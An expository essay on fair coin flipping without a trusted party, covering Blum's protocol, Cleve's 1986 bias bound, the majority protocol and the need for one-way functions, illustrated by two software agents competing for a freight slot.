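# Fair coin flipping without a trusted third party, and what it means for agreements between AI agents

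## Dividing one indivisible thing by a coin flip

In cryptography, coin flipping is the problem of producing one random bit (a 0 or a 1, standing for heads or tails) between two parties who do not trust each other and can only exchange messages. Blum (1981) posed it in *Coin Flipping by Telephone* with a story about Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and need to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads over the phone and Alice says the coin came up tails, he cannot check whether she is telling the truth. A neutral friend could flip the coin for them. Cryptographers have studied for more than four decades what the two can achieve without the friend, and much of the answer depends on how a fair flip is defined.

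Software agents that act for different owners can end up in the same position. Suppose agent A books freight for one company and agent B for another, and both want the last container slot on a ship that sails tonight. The slot is indivisible and worth v to each. They could fight over it by filing rival claims with the carrier and complaining about each other's paperwork, which would cost each side c whoever wins. If A wins the fight with probability p, A expects pv − c and B expects (1 − p)v − c. A fair flip gives each of them v/2 in expectation and costs almost nothing, so both prefer the flip whenever p is within c/v of one half. If v = $1,000 and c = $200, that means any p between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent that would win the fight nine times out of ten has no reason to accept even odds, though it might accept a coin weighted nine to one in its favor.

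Sometimes the agents have better options than a coin flip. If they can pay each other, one can take the slot and pay the other v/2, which leaves each with v/2 for certain rather than on average. Payments do even better when the slot is worth more to one agent, because they can ensure that agent gets it, while a fair coin does so only half the time. If a ship sails every week, the agents can take turns, though they still have to settle who goes first. That leaves the coin flip for one-off disputes between agents whose owners have not authorised payments, or between agents that cannot agree on a price because each has a reason to misstate what the slot is worth to it.

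### Four requirements

A coin flip must meet four requirements to settle the dispute. The first three each rule out a procedure that looks reasonable at first.

- **The bit is unpredictable.** Suppose A proposes to use the last digit of yesterday's closing oil price, with A winning on even digits. Neither agent can alter the digit and both can look it up, but A looked it up before making the proposal.
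- **Both sides see the same bit.** If each agent tosses its own virtual coin, both bits are perfectly random and they disagree half the time.
- **Neither side can bias the bit.** If A tosses the coin and reports the result, B cannot predict it and both end up with the same bit, but A wins whenever it chooses to lie.
- **The loser complies.** A can lose a flawless flip and file its claim with the carrier anyway.

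The cryptographic results concern the first three. Compliance requires something beyond the exchange of messages, such as the court where Blum's Alice and Bob could present their signed messages.

Maji, Prabhakaran and Sahai state the requirements for Blum's car more formally in *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping*. The transcript determines who gets the car, each party gets it with probability 1/2 if both are honest, and a cheat facing an honest opponent cannot significantly increase their own chance. The transcript requirement is useful for agents with owners, since either owner can read the messages afterwards and work out who won. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, required much less agreement. The two outputs only had to match with probability 1/2 + ε for some ε > 0, which is barely better than two private coins. Cleve chose a weak requirement because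 the aim was to prove impossibility, and a proof that covers even these protocols rules out more of them.

### The advantage of moving second

A round is an exchange in which each party sends the other one message. In Cleve's version, A computes something and sends its message, and then B does the same.

The order of messages within the round already lets the second sender cheat. Suppose each agent sends a random bit, and the result is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. A gets the slot on a 1, and B gets it on a 0. One honest random bit is enough to make the XOR random, provided that the other bit does not depend on it. But B sends second, so it can copy A's bit, which makes the XOR 0 and gives B the slot.

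Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* that the difficulty would disappear if messages were truly simultaneous. An agent that received nothing could output its own random bit, and the silent agent would have gained nothing. On a real network, somebody's message arrives first, so cryptographers usually assume a "rushing" cheater, who can wait for the honest party's message in each round before deciding what to send.

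A commitment removes this advantage. It is a message that fixes a hidden value the sender can later reveal but not change. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares it to a locked opaque box. The receiver holds the box but cannot see inside (the commitment is hiding), and the sender holds the key but can no longer change the contents (the commitment is binding).

In practice the box can be a hash value. A cryptographic hash function H, such as SHA-3, is a public function that turns an input of any length into a short scrambled output. A picks its bit b and a random 256-bit string s, computes c = H(b, s), and sends c to B. B replies with its own bit, unhidden. A then reveals b and s, B recomputes H(b, s) and checks that it equals c, and both take the XOR of the two bits. Without s, B could learn A's bit before replying by computing H(0) and H(1) and seeing which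 matched c.

Rotem works out how safe this is if H behaves like a truly random function whose outputs have the same length, λ, as the string. The cheater can evaluate H q times. B learns nothing about b unless one of its q attempts contains the exact string s, so its chance of guessing b is at most 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q). A can cheat only by finding two different openings with the same hash value. Any pair of its attempts might collide, so the bound on A's chance of success grows with the square of q and equals (q² + 1)/2^λ. For λ = 256 and a cheater who can make 2^80 evaluations, about 10^24, B's edge over a blind guess is around 10^−53 and A's chance of a double opening is around 10^−29. Both bounds are negligible in the cryptographer's sense, meaning they shrink faster than one over any polynomial as λ grows.

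Real hash functions are not random functions, so for SHA-3 these figures rest on an assumption. A more basic assumption is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Rotem also shows how to build a commitment from a one-way function f that never sends two inputs to the same output. A picks a random x and sends f(x), together with b masked by a bit computed from x that is hard to guess from f(x). Only one x produces f(x), so A cannot change b later, even with unlimited computing power. To learn b, B would have to work out the masking bit from f(x), which it cannot do in feasible time.

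No commitment protects both parties against unlimited computing power, so a flip that relies on one is secure only if at least one party lacks the computing power to cheat. Moran, Naor and Segev note in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that any one-way function suffices for Blum's kind of flip, and that Impagliazzo and Luby proved that one-way functions are also necessary for it, but nobody has proved that such functions exist.

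Published attacks sometimes break particular candidates, and AI now helps to find them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects a system in production, and neither target is a hash function. For the hash function SHA-256, another common choice for commitments, practical collision attacks published in 2026 reach 35 of 64 steps. The freight agents' commitment also needs to stay secret only for the few seconds the flip takes, far less time than an encrypted archive. If B manages to open it next year, A isn't harmed, because the flip will be over.

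### Silence, default outputs and bias

A commitment stops A from changing its bit, but it does not force A to reveal it. Once A receives B's bit, A knows the result and B does not. If A dislikes the result, it can abort, meaning it stops sending the messages the protocol requires. Rotem's assurance that the bit is essentially unbiased applies only to runs that both parties complete.

B now needs a rule for what to do. An honest party's default output is the bit it outputs if the other party aborts at a given point. Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri (2021) call this a backup value in *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping*. It can change from one round to the next as messages come in. In Cleve's set-up, each party can compute its current default output before the other's next message arrives, so it always has one ready. Haitner and colleagues stress that the honest party must output a bit whatever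 happens, even if it has caught the other party cheating. This is the realistic version of the problem for the agents, since the ship leaves tonight with someone's container in the slot.

B also has to tell an abort from a slow connection. Chung and colleagues assume that every honest message arrives by the start of the next round, so a missing message proves an abort. Two agents on the open internet would have to agree on deadlines to get something similar.

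Bias is how far a cheating party can move the probability of an outcome away from one half. If A can cheat to win the slot with probability 0.6, the bias is 0.1. If the slot is worth $1,000, A then expects $600 and B $400, instead of $500 each. In general, a bias of ε on a slot worth v transfers an expected εv from the honest party's owner to the cheat's. The largest possible bias is 0.5, which lets the cheat choose the result. Cleve measures bias only on the honest party's output, because a faulty party can output anything.

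The simplest cheat to analyse is the fail-stop adversary, which follows the protocol but may abort at any point, based on everything it has seen so far. Moran and colleagues give fail-stop adversaries unlimited computing power, while Chung and colleagues consider both limited and unlimited ones. A malicious adversary can also send false messages or choose bits that are supposed to be random. In the flip above, a fail-stop adversary can do nearly everything a cheating A can, because after A has committed and B has replied, A can either open the box or stay silent.

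### Strong and weak fairness

Strong fairness means that a cheating party cannot noticeably bias the honest party's output in either direction, even by aborting. Weak fairness means that a cheating party cannot raise its own chance of winning, though it may lower it. Every strongly fair protocol is also weakly fair, but a weakly fair protocol need not be strongly fair, as the freight agents' flip shows.

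Let q now be the chance that B's default output awards the slot to A. An A that wants to win opens the box when it has won and aborts when it has lost, which gives it the slot with probability 1/2 + q/2. An A that wants to lose does the reverse and gets the slot with probability q/2. Here is what this means for three possible rules:

| If A refuses to open | A's chance when it tries to win | A's chance when it tries to lose |
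| --- | --- | --- |
| B takes the slot | 1/2 | 0 |
| B tosses a fresh coin | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| A takes the slot | 1 | 1/2 |

The upward bias is q/2 and the downward bias is (1 − q)/2, so the two always add up to one half. Changing the default output only shifts bias from one direction to the other, so none of the three rules makes this flip strongly fair. A fresh coin splits the bias equally, which still lets A get an expected value of $750 out of $1,000.

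Under the forfeit rule in the first row, a party that aborts loses the flip. A can then bias the result only toward its own loss, which it has no reason to do, so the flip is weakly fair. Maji and colleagues observe that counting an abort as a loss makes any flip weakly fair if a cheater's only power is to force an abort after seeing the coin.

That seems to be enough for two agents who both want the slot, but Maji and colleagues call it a non-trivial assumption that both parties want the prize. If A learns during the flip that the slot carries a penalty clause, it will want to lose, and under the forfeit rule it can make sure B gets the slot by quitting. Broken connections are a more ordinary problem. If the connection fails at the wrong moment, each agent sees the other fall silent and may conclude that it has won. Chung and colleagues avoid this by having the parties post their messages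 publicly, for instance on a blockchain, so that there is no dispute about who missed the deadline. Moran and colleagues want more than Blum's guarantee for a similar reason, which is that an adversary who controls the communication channel can cut off an honest party. Most cryptographers after Blum worked on strong fairness, which Cleve proved in 1986 to be impossible for two parties.

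## 1981 to 1985: the first protocols for flipping a coin at a distance

Blum's divorced couple can settle who gets the car with the same three messages as the freight agents. Alice commits to a bit a, Bob sends a bit b, and Alice opens her commitment. Bob gets the car if a XOR b is 0, and Alice gets it if a XOR b is 1. Blum first described this as a guessing game. Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a one-way function. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then sends x, and Bob computes f(x) to check that she has not switched numbers. If a is the parity of x and b is Bob's guess, a XOR b is 0 exactly when he guesses right.

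An ordinary one-way function is not enough for this version. It only has to make x as a whole hard to recover, so f(x) could still reveal whether x is even. Blum wanted a function that would hide this too, but warned that none might exist, so he built the full protocol on square roots instead.

### Blum's protocol with square roots

Bob picks two large secret primes, each of which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice their product n. Alice picks a random x below n that shares no factor with n, and sends Bob the remainder when x² is divided by n. That remainder has four square roots, in two pairs: x and n − x, and y and n − y. The pairs differ in their Jacobi symbol, a value of +1 or −1 that anyone can compute quickly from a number and n without knowing the primes. Bob guesses the symbol of x. Alice then reveals x, and Bob squares it to check that it matches the remainder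 she sent, and computes its symbol to see whether he guessed correctly.

If n = 21, the product of 3 and 7, Alice might pick 2 and send its square, 4. The square roots of 4 are 2, 19, 5 and 16, since 19², 5² and 16² all leave remainder 4 on division by 21. The roots 2 and 19 have symbol −1, and 5 and 16 have symbol +1. Bob knows the primes and can list all four roots, but he cannot tell which one Alice picked, so he guesses right exactly half the time. If he guesses −1, Alice loses and would like to claim that she picked 5. But anyone who knows both 2 and 5 can factor n, because 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7. With the 80-digit primes that Blum proposed, finding a root from the other pair is as hard as factoring a 160-digit number, which Blum assumed a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers could not do in five years.

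The commitment stops Alice from choosing x to suit Bob's guess, but Bob can cheat before the flip begins by choosing a bad n. If both primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4, all four roots have the same symbol. Bob can then compute any root and guess correctly every time. Blum therefore had Alice test n. Bob sends her 80 squares, she picks +1 or −1 at random for each, and he must reply with a root that has the symbol she picked. With a bad n, Bob can produce only one symbol per square, so he passes all 80 tests with probability 2^−80.

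### When Alice refuses to open

Blum proposed using a court to deal with a refusal to open. Alice and Bob sign their messages, and if one of them walks away, a judge collects the messages and makes them finish the flip. Blum noted in a footnote that Alice might have "decided she did not like the result". The judge's steps are so mechanical that Blum suggested viewing the judge as a computer. However, if Bob never answers Alice's opening message, he can turn up later, say that he did send a guess, and have the judge enforce the flip. Blum therefore advised Alice to get a letter from the judge declaring the flip over.

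Without a court, Bob needs a default output if Alice aborts. As with the freight agents, a fresh coin gives Alice a 3/4 chance of the car, a bias of 1/4, while the forfeit rule keeps her chance at 1/2. Bob gains nothing from aborting under either rule, because he must send his bit before he learns anything about the result. The fresh-coin rule therefore favors whoever makes the commitment, so the parties would need a fair coin to assign that role.

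Starting again after a failed flip is worse than either rule. Suppose the parties allow k attempts and treat a refusal in the last one as a loss. Alice can abort every attempt that goes against her, so she loses only if all k do. Her chance of winning is 1 − 2^−k, or about 97% with five attempts. Developers could easily build this mistake into software agents, since network programs routinely retry when a connection drops.

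### The majority protocol

The forfeit rule lets Alice lose on purpose, so strong fairness required a protocol in which an abort has little effect on the result in either direction. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping* (Beimel, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) credits the first such protocol to Awerbuch, Blum, Chor, Goldwasser and Micali, who described it in a 1985 manuscript about agreement in networks of computers. The protocol flips many coins and lets the majority decide, so a single abort can spoil at most one of them.

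Cleve gave a two-party version the following year. It uses a trapdoor function, a one-way function that is easy to invert with a secret key. Alice is the party who commits, and the protocol runs as follows.

1. Alice picks r random bits, locks each one with its own key, and sends Bob all the locked bits at once.
2. In each round Bob sends a random bit, and Alice replies with the key to her bit for that round. The XOR of the two bits is the result of the round.
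3. After r rounds (r is odd), whoever has won more of them wins the flip.
4. If Alice fails to send a valid key, Bob carries on alone. He tosses a coin for that round and for each one that remains, and then takes the majority.

Bob's default output therefore reflects the score so far, whereas in a single flip he has no earlier results to use. Alice still learns the result of each round just before he does. If she dislikes it, she can withhold the key, and Bob then replaces that result with a fresh toss. The later rounds would have been fair tosses anyway, so she gains only that one replacement.

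Suppose r = 101 and Alice plans to abort in round 1 if it goes against her. The round goes against her with probability 1/2, and Bob's replacement toss then reverses the result with probability 1/2. The reversal changes the winner only if the other 100 rounds split exactly 50–50, which has probability C(100, 50)/2^100 ≈ 0.080, where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 rounds out of 100. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 0.020, so Alice's chance of winning rises by about 2 percentage points. She would gain the same amount by choosing any other round in advance, because all rounds count equally.

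She can do better by aborting at the first round that goes against her. One almost certainly will, so she no longer wastes half her chances. The replacement toss helps her only in runs that would have left her one short, with 50 wins out of 101, and then it succeeds half the time. Her gain is C(101, 50)/2^102 ≈ 0.039. No other stopping rule can beat this, since a single fresh toss cannot make her win a run that would have left her two or more short. Khorasgani, Maji and colleagues derive the same formula in *Efficient Distributed Coin-tossing Protocols* for a slightly different attacker, who watches n parties each toss a coin and can make one of them toss again. They too note that it doesn't matter which losing toss the attacker picks.

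The formula gives these values for other numbers of rounds:

| Rounds | Largest bias | Expected gain to a cheat on a $1,000 slot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.250 | $250 |
| 5 | 0.156 | $156 |
| 101 | 0.039 | $39 |
| 1,001 | 0.013 | $13 |
| 10,001 | 0.004 | $4 |

With one round, the protocol is Blum's flip with a fresh coin, and the bias is again 1/4. For large r the bias is close to 1/√(2πr), so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. The square root arises because the number of wins in r fair tosses typically differs from r/2 by about √r/2. The probability is therefore spread over roughly √r totals, and a score right at the edge of a majority has a probability of order 1/√r.

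Reducing the bias to one percentage point takes about 1,600 rounds. If each round takes a twentieth of a second over the internet, the flip lasts 80 seconds, which is short enough for the freight agents. Reducing the bias to a tenth of a percentage point would take more than two hours.

A cleverer scoring rule doesn't obviously help. Alice's chance of winning, given the messages so far, starts at 1/2 and ends at 0 or 1. Because each message moves it up as much as down on average, the expected squares of the moves add up to the variance of a fair bit, which is 1/4. With r messages, a typical move is therefore about 1/(2√r). Beimel and colleagues describe how Cleve and Impagliazzo turned this into an attack. With a probability that does not shrink as r grows, at least one message moves the chance by about 1/√r, and a party about to send such a message can abort instead. The attacker must be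 able to compute that chance during the flip, and later protocols achieved a smaller bias by making this computation infeasible. Cleve proved in 1986 that the bias cannot fall below order 1/r.

### Why one side can force the result with unlimited computing power

All of these protocols assume that a cheater cannot do certain computations. If Alice could factor any number instantly, she could always win Blum's flip. She would send 4, wait for Bob's guess, and reveal 2 or 5, whichever made him wrong. If the commitment binds her absolutely, Bob can cheat instead, because with enough computing power he can work out a from the commitment before he replies. In any protocol where two honest parties always agree on a winner, one side can guarantee a win if it has enough computing power.

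To see why, we can draw all possible conversations as a single tree. At each branching point, one party chooses among the messages an honest party might send, and every path ends in a leaf marked with the winner's name. (If the messages don't settle who won, we add a last exchange in which each party announces its output.) We then work backwards from the leaves. Where it is Alice's turn, we mark the point "Alice" if at least one branch leads to a point marked "Alice", and "Bob" otherwise. Where it is Bob's turn, we mark the point "Alice" if every branch leads to a point marked "Alice", and "Bob" otherwise.

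The marks eventually reach the start of the conversation. If the start is marked "Alice", she has a message at each of her turns that keeps the conversation on points marked "Alice", and every reply an honest Bob might send leads to another such point. The conversation therefore ends at a leaf where she wins. Bob's private coin tosses don't protect him, because her strategy works whatever they were. If the start is marked "Bob", he can force a win in the same way. The same argument proves that one player can always force a win in a finite game without draws, such as Nim.

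*Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010) states that, for each outcome, either Alice can force it on an honest Bob or Bob can force the opposite outcome on an honest Alice. Alice has the winning strategy in Blum's flip, and Bob has it in the freight agents' version with a one-to-one function.

The proof relies on honest parties always ending up with a winner. In *Tight Bounds for Classical and Quantum Coin Flipping*, Hänggi and Wullschleger (2010) worked out what the parties gain by letting some honest flips fail, meaning that they produce no winner. If honest flips fail with probability a, where a is at most 1/2, the best protocol that treats both sides alike limits a cheat with unlimited computing power to a winning chance of 1 − √(a/2). The cheat can still win 90% of the time when 2% of honest flips fail, but only half the time when half of them fail. A simple protocol achieves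 the latter. Alice tosses a coin and announces who it favors, Bob tosses his own, and the result stands only if the two agree.

That protocol doesn't solve the couple's problem, because they still have to decide what happens to the car when the coins disagree. If they repeat the flip until the coins agree, Alice can announce her own name every time and wait for Bob's coin to match.

Alice and Bob can limit even a cheat with unlimited computing power if they exchange quantum states, such as photons, instead of ordinary bits. Hänggi and Wullschleger recount the main results. Mochon showed that when each side only wants to win, the bias can be as small as the parties like. Kitaev proved that when the protocol has to limit bias in both directions, one side can always force some outcome with probability at least 1/√2, about 0.707. Chailloux and Kerenidis found protocols that come arbitrarily close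 to that limit. These results assume noiseless equipment and unlimited quantum memory. Two software agents on the internet exchange classical messages, so the forcing argument applies to them.

### Coin flipping requires one-way functions

The whole tree is far too large for any real computer to search, since a flip whose messages total 1,000 bits can have up to 2^1000 leaves. The agents can therefore have a secure protocol if some computations are hard enough, and cryptographers have asked how little hardness is enough. In 1989, Impagliazzo and Luby proved that Blum's kind of flip requires one-way functions, but their proof covered only flips with negligible bias.

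That left open whether a much less secure flip could rely on a weaker assumption. Maji and colleagues ruled this out in 2010 for protocols with a fixed number of rounds. Haitner and Omri removed the restriction on rounds in 2011, for biases up to about 0.207. *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* (Berman, Haitner and Tentes, 2021), first presented in 2014, extended the result to every constant bias below 1/2.

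| Proof | Bias for which one-way functions are necessary | Protocols covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impagliazzo and Luby, 1989 | Negligible (later extended to order 1/√r for r rounds) | Any number of rounds |
| Maji and colleagues, 2010 | Anything noticeably below 1/2 | Fixed number of rounds |
| Haitner and Omri, 2011 | Up to (√2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.207 | Any number of rounds, but only flips that limit bias in both directions |
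| Berman and colleagues, 2014 | Any constant below 1/2, such as 0.4999 | Any number of rounds |

All four proofs assume that one-way functions do not exist and build an efficient cheat. If every easily computed function is also easy to invert, the cheat can invert the function that turns the two parties' private coin tosses into the messages they exchange. It can then generate a random set of coin tosses that could have led to the conversation so far. At every turn, Haitner and Omri's cheat picks at random from only those sets that also lead to the result it wants, and sends the next message that those tosses call for.

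If the inversions are perfect, the trick gives at least one party a chance of 0.707 or more of getting a 1. To see this, let P(m) be the probability of a conversation m in an honest flip, and consider only conversations that end in a 1. If both parties used the trick to aim for 1, each such conversation would occur with probability 2P(m), because they would be sampling from the half of honest flips that end in 1. The probability of a conversation is a product of factors for Alice's messages and factors for Bob's. So if P_A(m) is its probability when only Alice cheats, and P_B(m) when only Bob does, then P_A(m)·P_B(m) = P(m)·2P(m). The square root of this is √2·P(m), which sums to √2/2 over all conversations that end in 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √(w_A·w_B), where w_A is the chance of a 1 when only Alice cheats and w_B is the chance when only Bob does. Hence w_A·w_B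 ≥ 1/2, so w_A and w_B can't both be below √(1/2), which is about 0.707.

The calculation doesn't show which of the two can cheat successfully. If Alice wants a 1 and Bob wants a 0, it might be Bob, and his cheating would make him more likely to lose. The 2011 result therefore does not cover flips like Blum's, where each side only has to stop the other from winning too often.

Berman and colleagues got further by applying the trick repeatedly. Their second-level cheat samples from conversations between a first-level cheat and an honest opponent, a third-level cheat samples from conversations between a second-level cheat and an honest opponent, and so on. Suppose Alice has a set of winning conversations that Bob cannot steer away from, and an honest flip lands in this set with probability α. Each level multiplies the probability of landing in the set by at least 1/p, where p is Alice's chance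 of winning at the level before. With α = 0.01, the first level starts from p = 1/2 and raises the probability to at least 0.02. If p then stayed below 0.9, the probability would exceed 1 within about 40 levels. That is impossible, so a cheat at one of those levels must win at least 90% of the time. When α is too small for this to work, a longer argument shows that one of the two parties still has a nearly certain win.

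The inversions were the hardest part of the proof. An inverter that works on typical conversations may fail on the unusual ones that a cheat brings about, and much of the paper is devoted to showing that these do not differ too much from typical ones.

With a bias of 0.499, the honest party has only a one in a thousand chance of getting the car. Even that much protection against an efficient cheat requires that one-way functions exist, if the parties exchange only classical messages.

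## 1986: Cleve's proof that one side can always bias the result

The majority protocol leaves a bias of order 1/√r. In 1986, Cleve proved that no protocol can make the bias negligible. His theorem covers every protocol with a fixed number of rounds r, where in each round A sends a message and B replies. If A and B output the same bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε when both are honest, then at least one of them has an efficient way to cheat that biases the other's output by at least ε/(4r + 1).

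Two honest freight agents should always agree on who gets the slot, so ε = 1/2 and the bound is 1/(8r + 2), the form Moran and colleagues cite. For r = 101, the bound is 1/810, or about 0.12 percentage points.

The bound is rightly zero when ε = 0, because two agents that each toss a private coin agree half the time and neither can influence the other's coin. To agree more often than that, they have to exchange messages, and the proof shows that one of them can cheat by withholding a message.

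### Default outputs from start to finish

The proof follows the two agents' default outputs through the flip. Cleve numbers them as follows.

- **a_i** is A's output if B aborts in round i, for i from 1 to r. If B never aborts, A outputs a_(r+1).
- **b_i** is B's output if A aborts in round i + 1, for i from 0 to r − 1. If A never aborts, B outputs b_r.

The indices differ because A sends first in each round. If A aborts in round 1, B has received nothing, so its default is b_0. If B aborts in round 1, A has received nothing either, and its default is a_1. Each agent can compute its current default just before it sends its next message. If the protocol requires a fresh coin toss after an abort, the agent can toss the coin in advance and store the result.

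The defaults become available in this order:

b_0, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, …, a_r, b_r, a_(r+1)

Both b_0 and a_1 exist before anyone has sent a message. Each message then lets its receiver replace one default with the next. B replaces b_0 with b_1 after A's first message, A replaces a_1 with a_2 after B's reply, and so on.

At the start, the two agents' defaults, a_1 and b_0, are independent because each depends only on that agent's private coin tosses. If at least one of them is a fair bit, they match exactly half the time. At the end, the defaults a_(r+1) and b_r are the outputs of an honest flip, which match with probability at least 1/2 + ε. The chance of a match therefore rises by at least ε over 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by ε/(2r) or more. The agent that sends this message can cheat, because it decides whether the other agent updates its default.

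### Two cheaters for every message

Suppose A is about to send its message in round i. A knows a_i, and B's current default is b_(i−1). If A aborts now, B outputs b_(i−1). If A sends the message and aborts in the next round, B outputs b_i. (In round r there is no next round, so A simply finishes the flip.)

A cannot see either of B's defaults, but it can use its own as a forecast. If the message raises the chance of a match, b_i is more likely than b_(i−1) to equal a_i. An A that wants B to output 1 therefore does the following:

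1. It follows the protocol honestly until it is about to send its message in round i.
2. It computes its own default a_i.
3. If a_i = 1, it sends the message and aborts in the next round, so B outputs b_i.
4. If a_i = 0, it aborts at once, so B outputs b_(i−1).

B then outputs 1 with probability

P(a_i = 1 and b_i = 1) + P(a_i = 0 and b_(i−1) = 1).

An A that wants a 0 does the same with the two values swapped, and B outputs 0 with probability

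P(a_i = 0 and b_i = 0) + P(a_i = 1 and b_(i−1) = 0).

We can now add the two lines. The terms with b_i cover the two ways in which a_i and b_i can be equal, so they add up to P(a_i = b_i). The terms with b_(i−1) cover the two ways in which a_i and b_(i−1) can differ, so they add up to 1 − P(a_i = b_(i−1)). To turn the probabilities into biases, we subtract 1/2 from each line, or 1 in total. What remains is

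sum of the two biases = P(a_i = b_i) − P(a_i = b_(i−1)).

The right-hand side is the amount by which A's message raises the chance of a match. If a message raises that chance by 0.1, for example, at least one of the two cheaters gets a bias of 0.05 or more.

B has a similar pair of cheaters for its message in round i. They compute b_i and then choose whether A will output a_i or a_(i+1). Their biases add up to P(b_i = a_(i+1)) − P(b_i = a_i), which is how much B's message raises the chance of a match. With two messages per round and two cheaters per message, there are 4r cheaters so far.

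### Adding up the biases

Written out in order, the sum of all 4r biases is

[P(a_1 = b_1) − P(a_1 = b_0)] + [P(b_1 = a_2) − P(b_1 = a_1)] + … + [P(b_r = a_(r+1)) − P(b_r = a_r)].

Almost everything cancels. The sum adds P(a_1 = b_1) in the first bracket and subtracts it in the second, and the same happens to every later term except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. It leaves

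P(b_r = a_(r+1)) − P(a_1 = b_0),

the final chance of a match minus the initial one. The final chance is at least 1/2 + ε. If the initial chance is 1/2, the 4r biases add up to at least ε, so at least one of them is ε/(4r) or more.

The initial chance could be higher than 1/2, though. Suppose the protocol tells each agent to output 1 if the other never sends anything. Then a_1 and b_0 always match, and the argument so far no longer works. But in such a protocol, A can force B to output 1 by staying silent from the start.

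Cleve therefore adds one more cheater, an A that aborts in round 1 before it has sent anything. B then outputs b_0. If m is the probability of the more likely value of b_0, this cheater's bias is m − 1/2. Because a_1 and b_0 are independent,

P(a_1 = b_0) = P(a_1 = 0)·P(b_0 = 0) + P(a_1 = 1)·P(b_0 = 1).

This is a weighted average of the two probabilities for b_0, so it cannot exceed the larger one, m. The 4r + 1 biases together are then at least

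(1/2 + ε − m) + (m − 1/2) = ε.

Their average is at least ε/(4r + 1), so one of them must be at least that large, which completes the proof.

### Two small cases

The exchange of unprotected random bits takes one round, in which A sends a bit and B replies with its own. The result, c, is the XOR of the two bits. Suppose an agent that doesn't yet know c tosses a fresh coin if the other aborts. A and B then start with independent fresh coins as their defaults, which match half the time. When A's bit arrives, B's default becomes c, but A's is still a fresh coin, so the chance of a match stays at 1/2. B's reply then gives c to A as well, and the chance of a match jumps from 1/2 to 1.

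Of the five cheaters, only the two that can withhold B's reply bias the result. The cheating B that wants a 0 sends its bit if c = 0 and aborts if c = 1, so A outputs 0 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, a bias of 1/4. The cheating B that wants a 1 has the same bias. The five biases average 1/10, which equals the bound for r = 1. Cleve's cheaters never lie, although a B that lied could choose the result outright.

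Blum's flip takes two rounds in Cleve's count. A commits and B sends its bit in round 1, and A opens its commitment in round 2. B has nothing left to say, so we can let it send an empty message. With the same fresh-coin rule as before, the defaults are as follows:

| Latest message | A's default | B's default | Chance of a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | a_1, a fresh coin | b_0, a fresh coin | 1/2 |
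| A commits | a_1, a fresh coin | b_1, a fresh coin | 1/2 |
| B sends its bit | a_2 = c | b_1, a fresh coin | 1/2 |
| A opens | a_2 = c | b_2 = c | 1 |
| B's empty message | a_3 = c | b_2 = c | 1 |

The commitment moves the jump from B's reply to A's opening but doesn't make the jump smaller. The two cheaters that can withhold the opening each get a bias of 1/4, and the other seven get none. The average bias is 1/18, which again equals the bound exactly, but the best cheater gets four and a half times that.

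With 101 flips, the majority protocol splits the jump of 1/2 into smaller steps across Alice's 101 openings, so her 202 cheaters have an average bias of 1/404, or about 0.25 percentage points. The two cheaters at the last opening have the largest bias, about 2 points each, because if the first 100 flips are tied, that opening decides the result. Alice can do better by watching every round and aborting at the first loss, which gives her the 3.9 points calculated earlier. Cleve's cheaters are simple enough to analyse in any protocol, but much stronger ones often exist.

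### A cheat that may abort in only one round

Most of the cheaters in Cleve's proof always abort in one of two rounds. The exceptions are those that can choose to finish the last round instead. Cohen, Haitner and colleagues showed in *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) that a cheater can keep at least half the bias while aborting only in a single round fixed in advance, and otherwise playing honestly to the end.

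They split one of Cleve's cheaters into two. Suppose the original wants a 1. The first new cheater aborts at once if its default is 0, as the original would, but completes the flip honestly if its default is 1. The second aborts in the next round if its default is 1, but completes the flip honestly if its default is 0. Together, they do everything the original does, and their honest parts make up one complete honest flip, which has no bias. Their two biases therefore add up to the original bias, so at least one new cheater achieves half the original bias or more. With perfect agreement, that guarantees a bias of 1/(16r + 4), or about 0.06 percentage points for r = 101.

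In Blum's flip, all of the bias comes from a party A that opens the commitment when it has won and goes silent when it has lost. A completes half its flips, and each unfinished one looks to B like a dropped connection.

### Why stronger cryptography does not help

A cheater in Cleve's proof runs the honest program, checks which bit it would output if the other side went silent, and uses that bit to decide when to stop. The cheater never has to open a commitment early or invert a one-way function, so the bound holds under any computational assumptions, as Moran and colleagues note. Longer keys or better hash functions make no difference, and neither does oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver learns one of a sender's two messages and the sender does not learn which.

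Berman and colleagues' cheaters have to invert functions, and Cleve and Impagliazzo's has to compute the exact chance of each result during the flip. Cleve's cheater instead uses a single sample, its own default output. This sample is a poor estimate of those chances, but it takes no extra computation because the honest program already produces it.

The proof doesn't identify which of the 4r + 1 cheaters succeeds, but an agent can find out by simulation. The protocol is public, so the agent can run both sides on its own machine, record every default, and estimate how much each message raises the chance of a match. With 101 rounds, there are 405 cheaters to compare. A few million simulated flips are enough to detect a bias of 0.12 percentage points.

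The theorem also limits other tasks that two agents might want to do fairly. Haitner and colleagues give the XOR of two private inputs as an example. Suppose a protocol always gave both agents the XOR of their inputs, even if one of them tried to abort. Each agent could then choose a random bit as its input, and the result would be a perfectly fair coin flip. Cleve's theorem rules out a protocol for that, so it also rules out the XOR protocol, however good the encryption.

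### What the proof assumes

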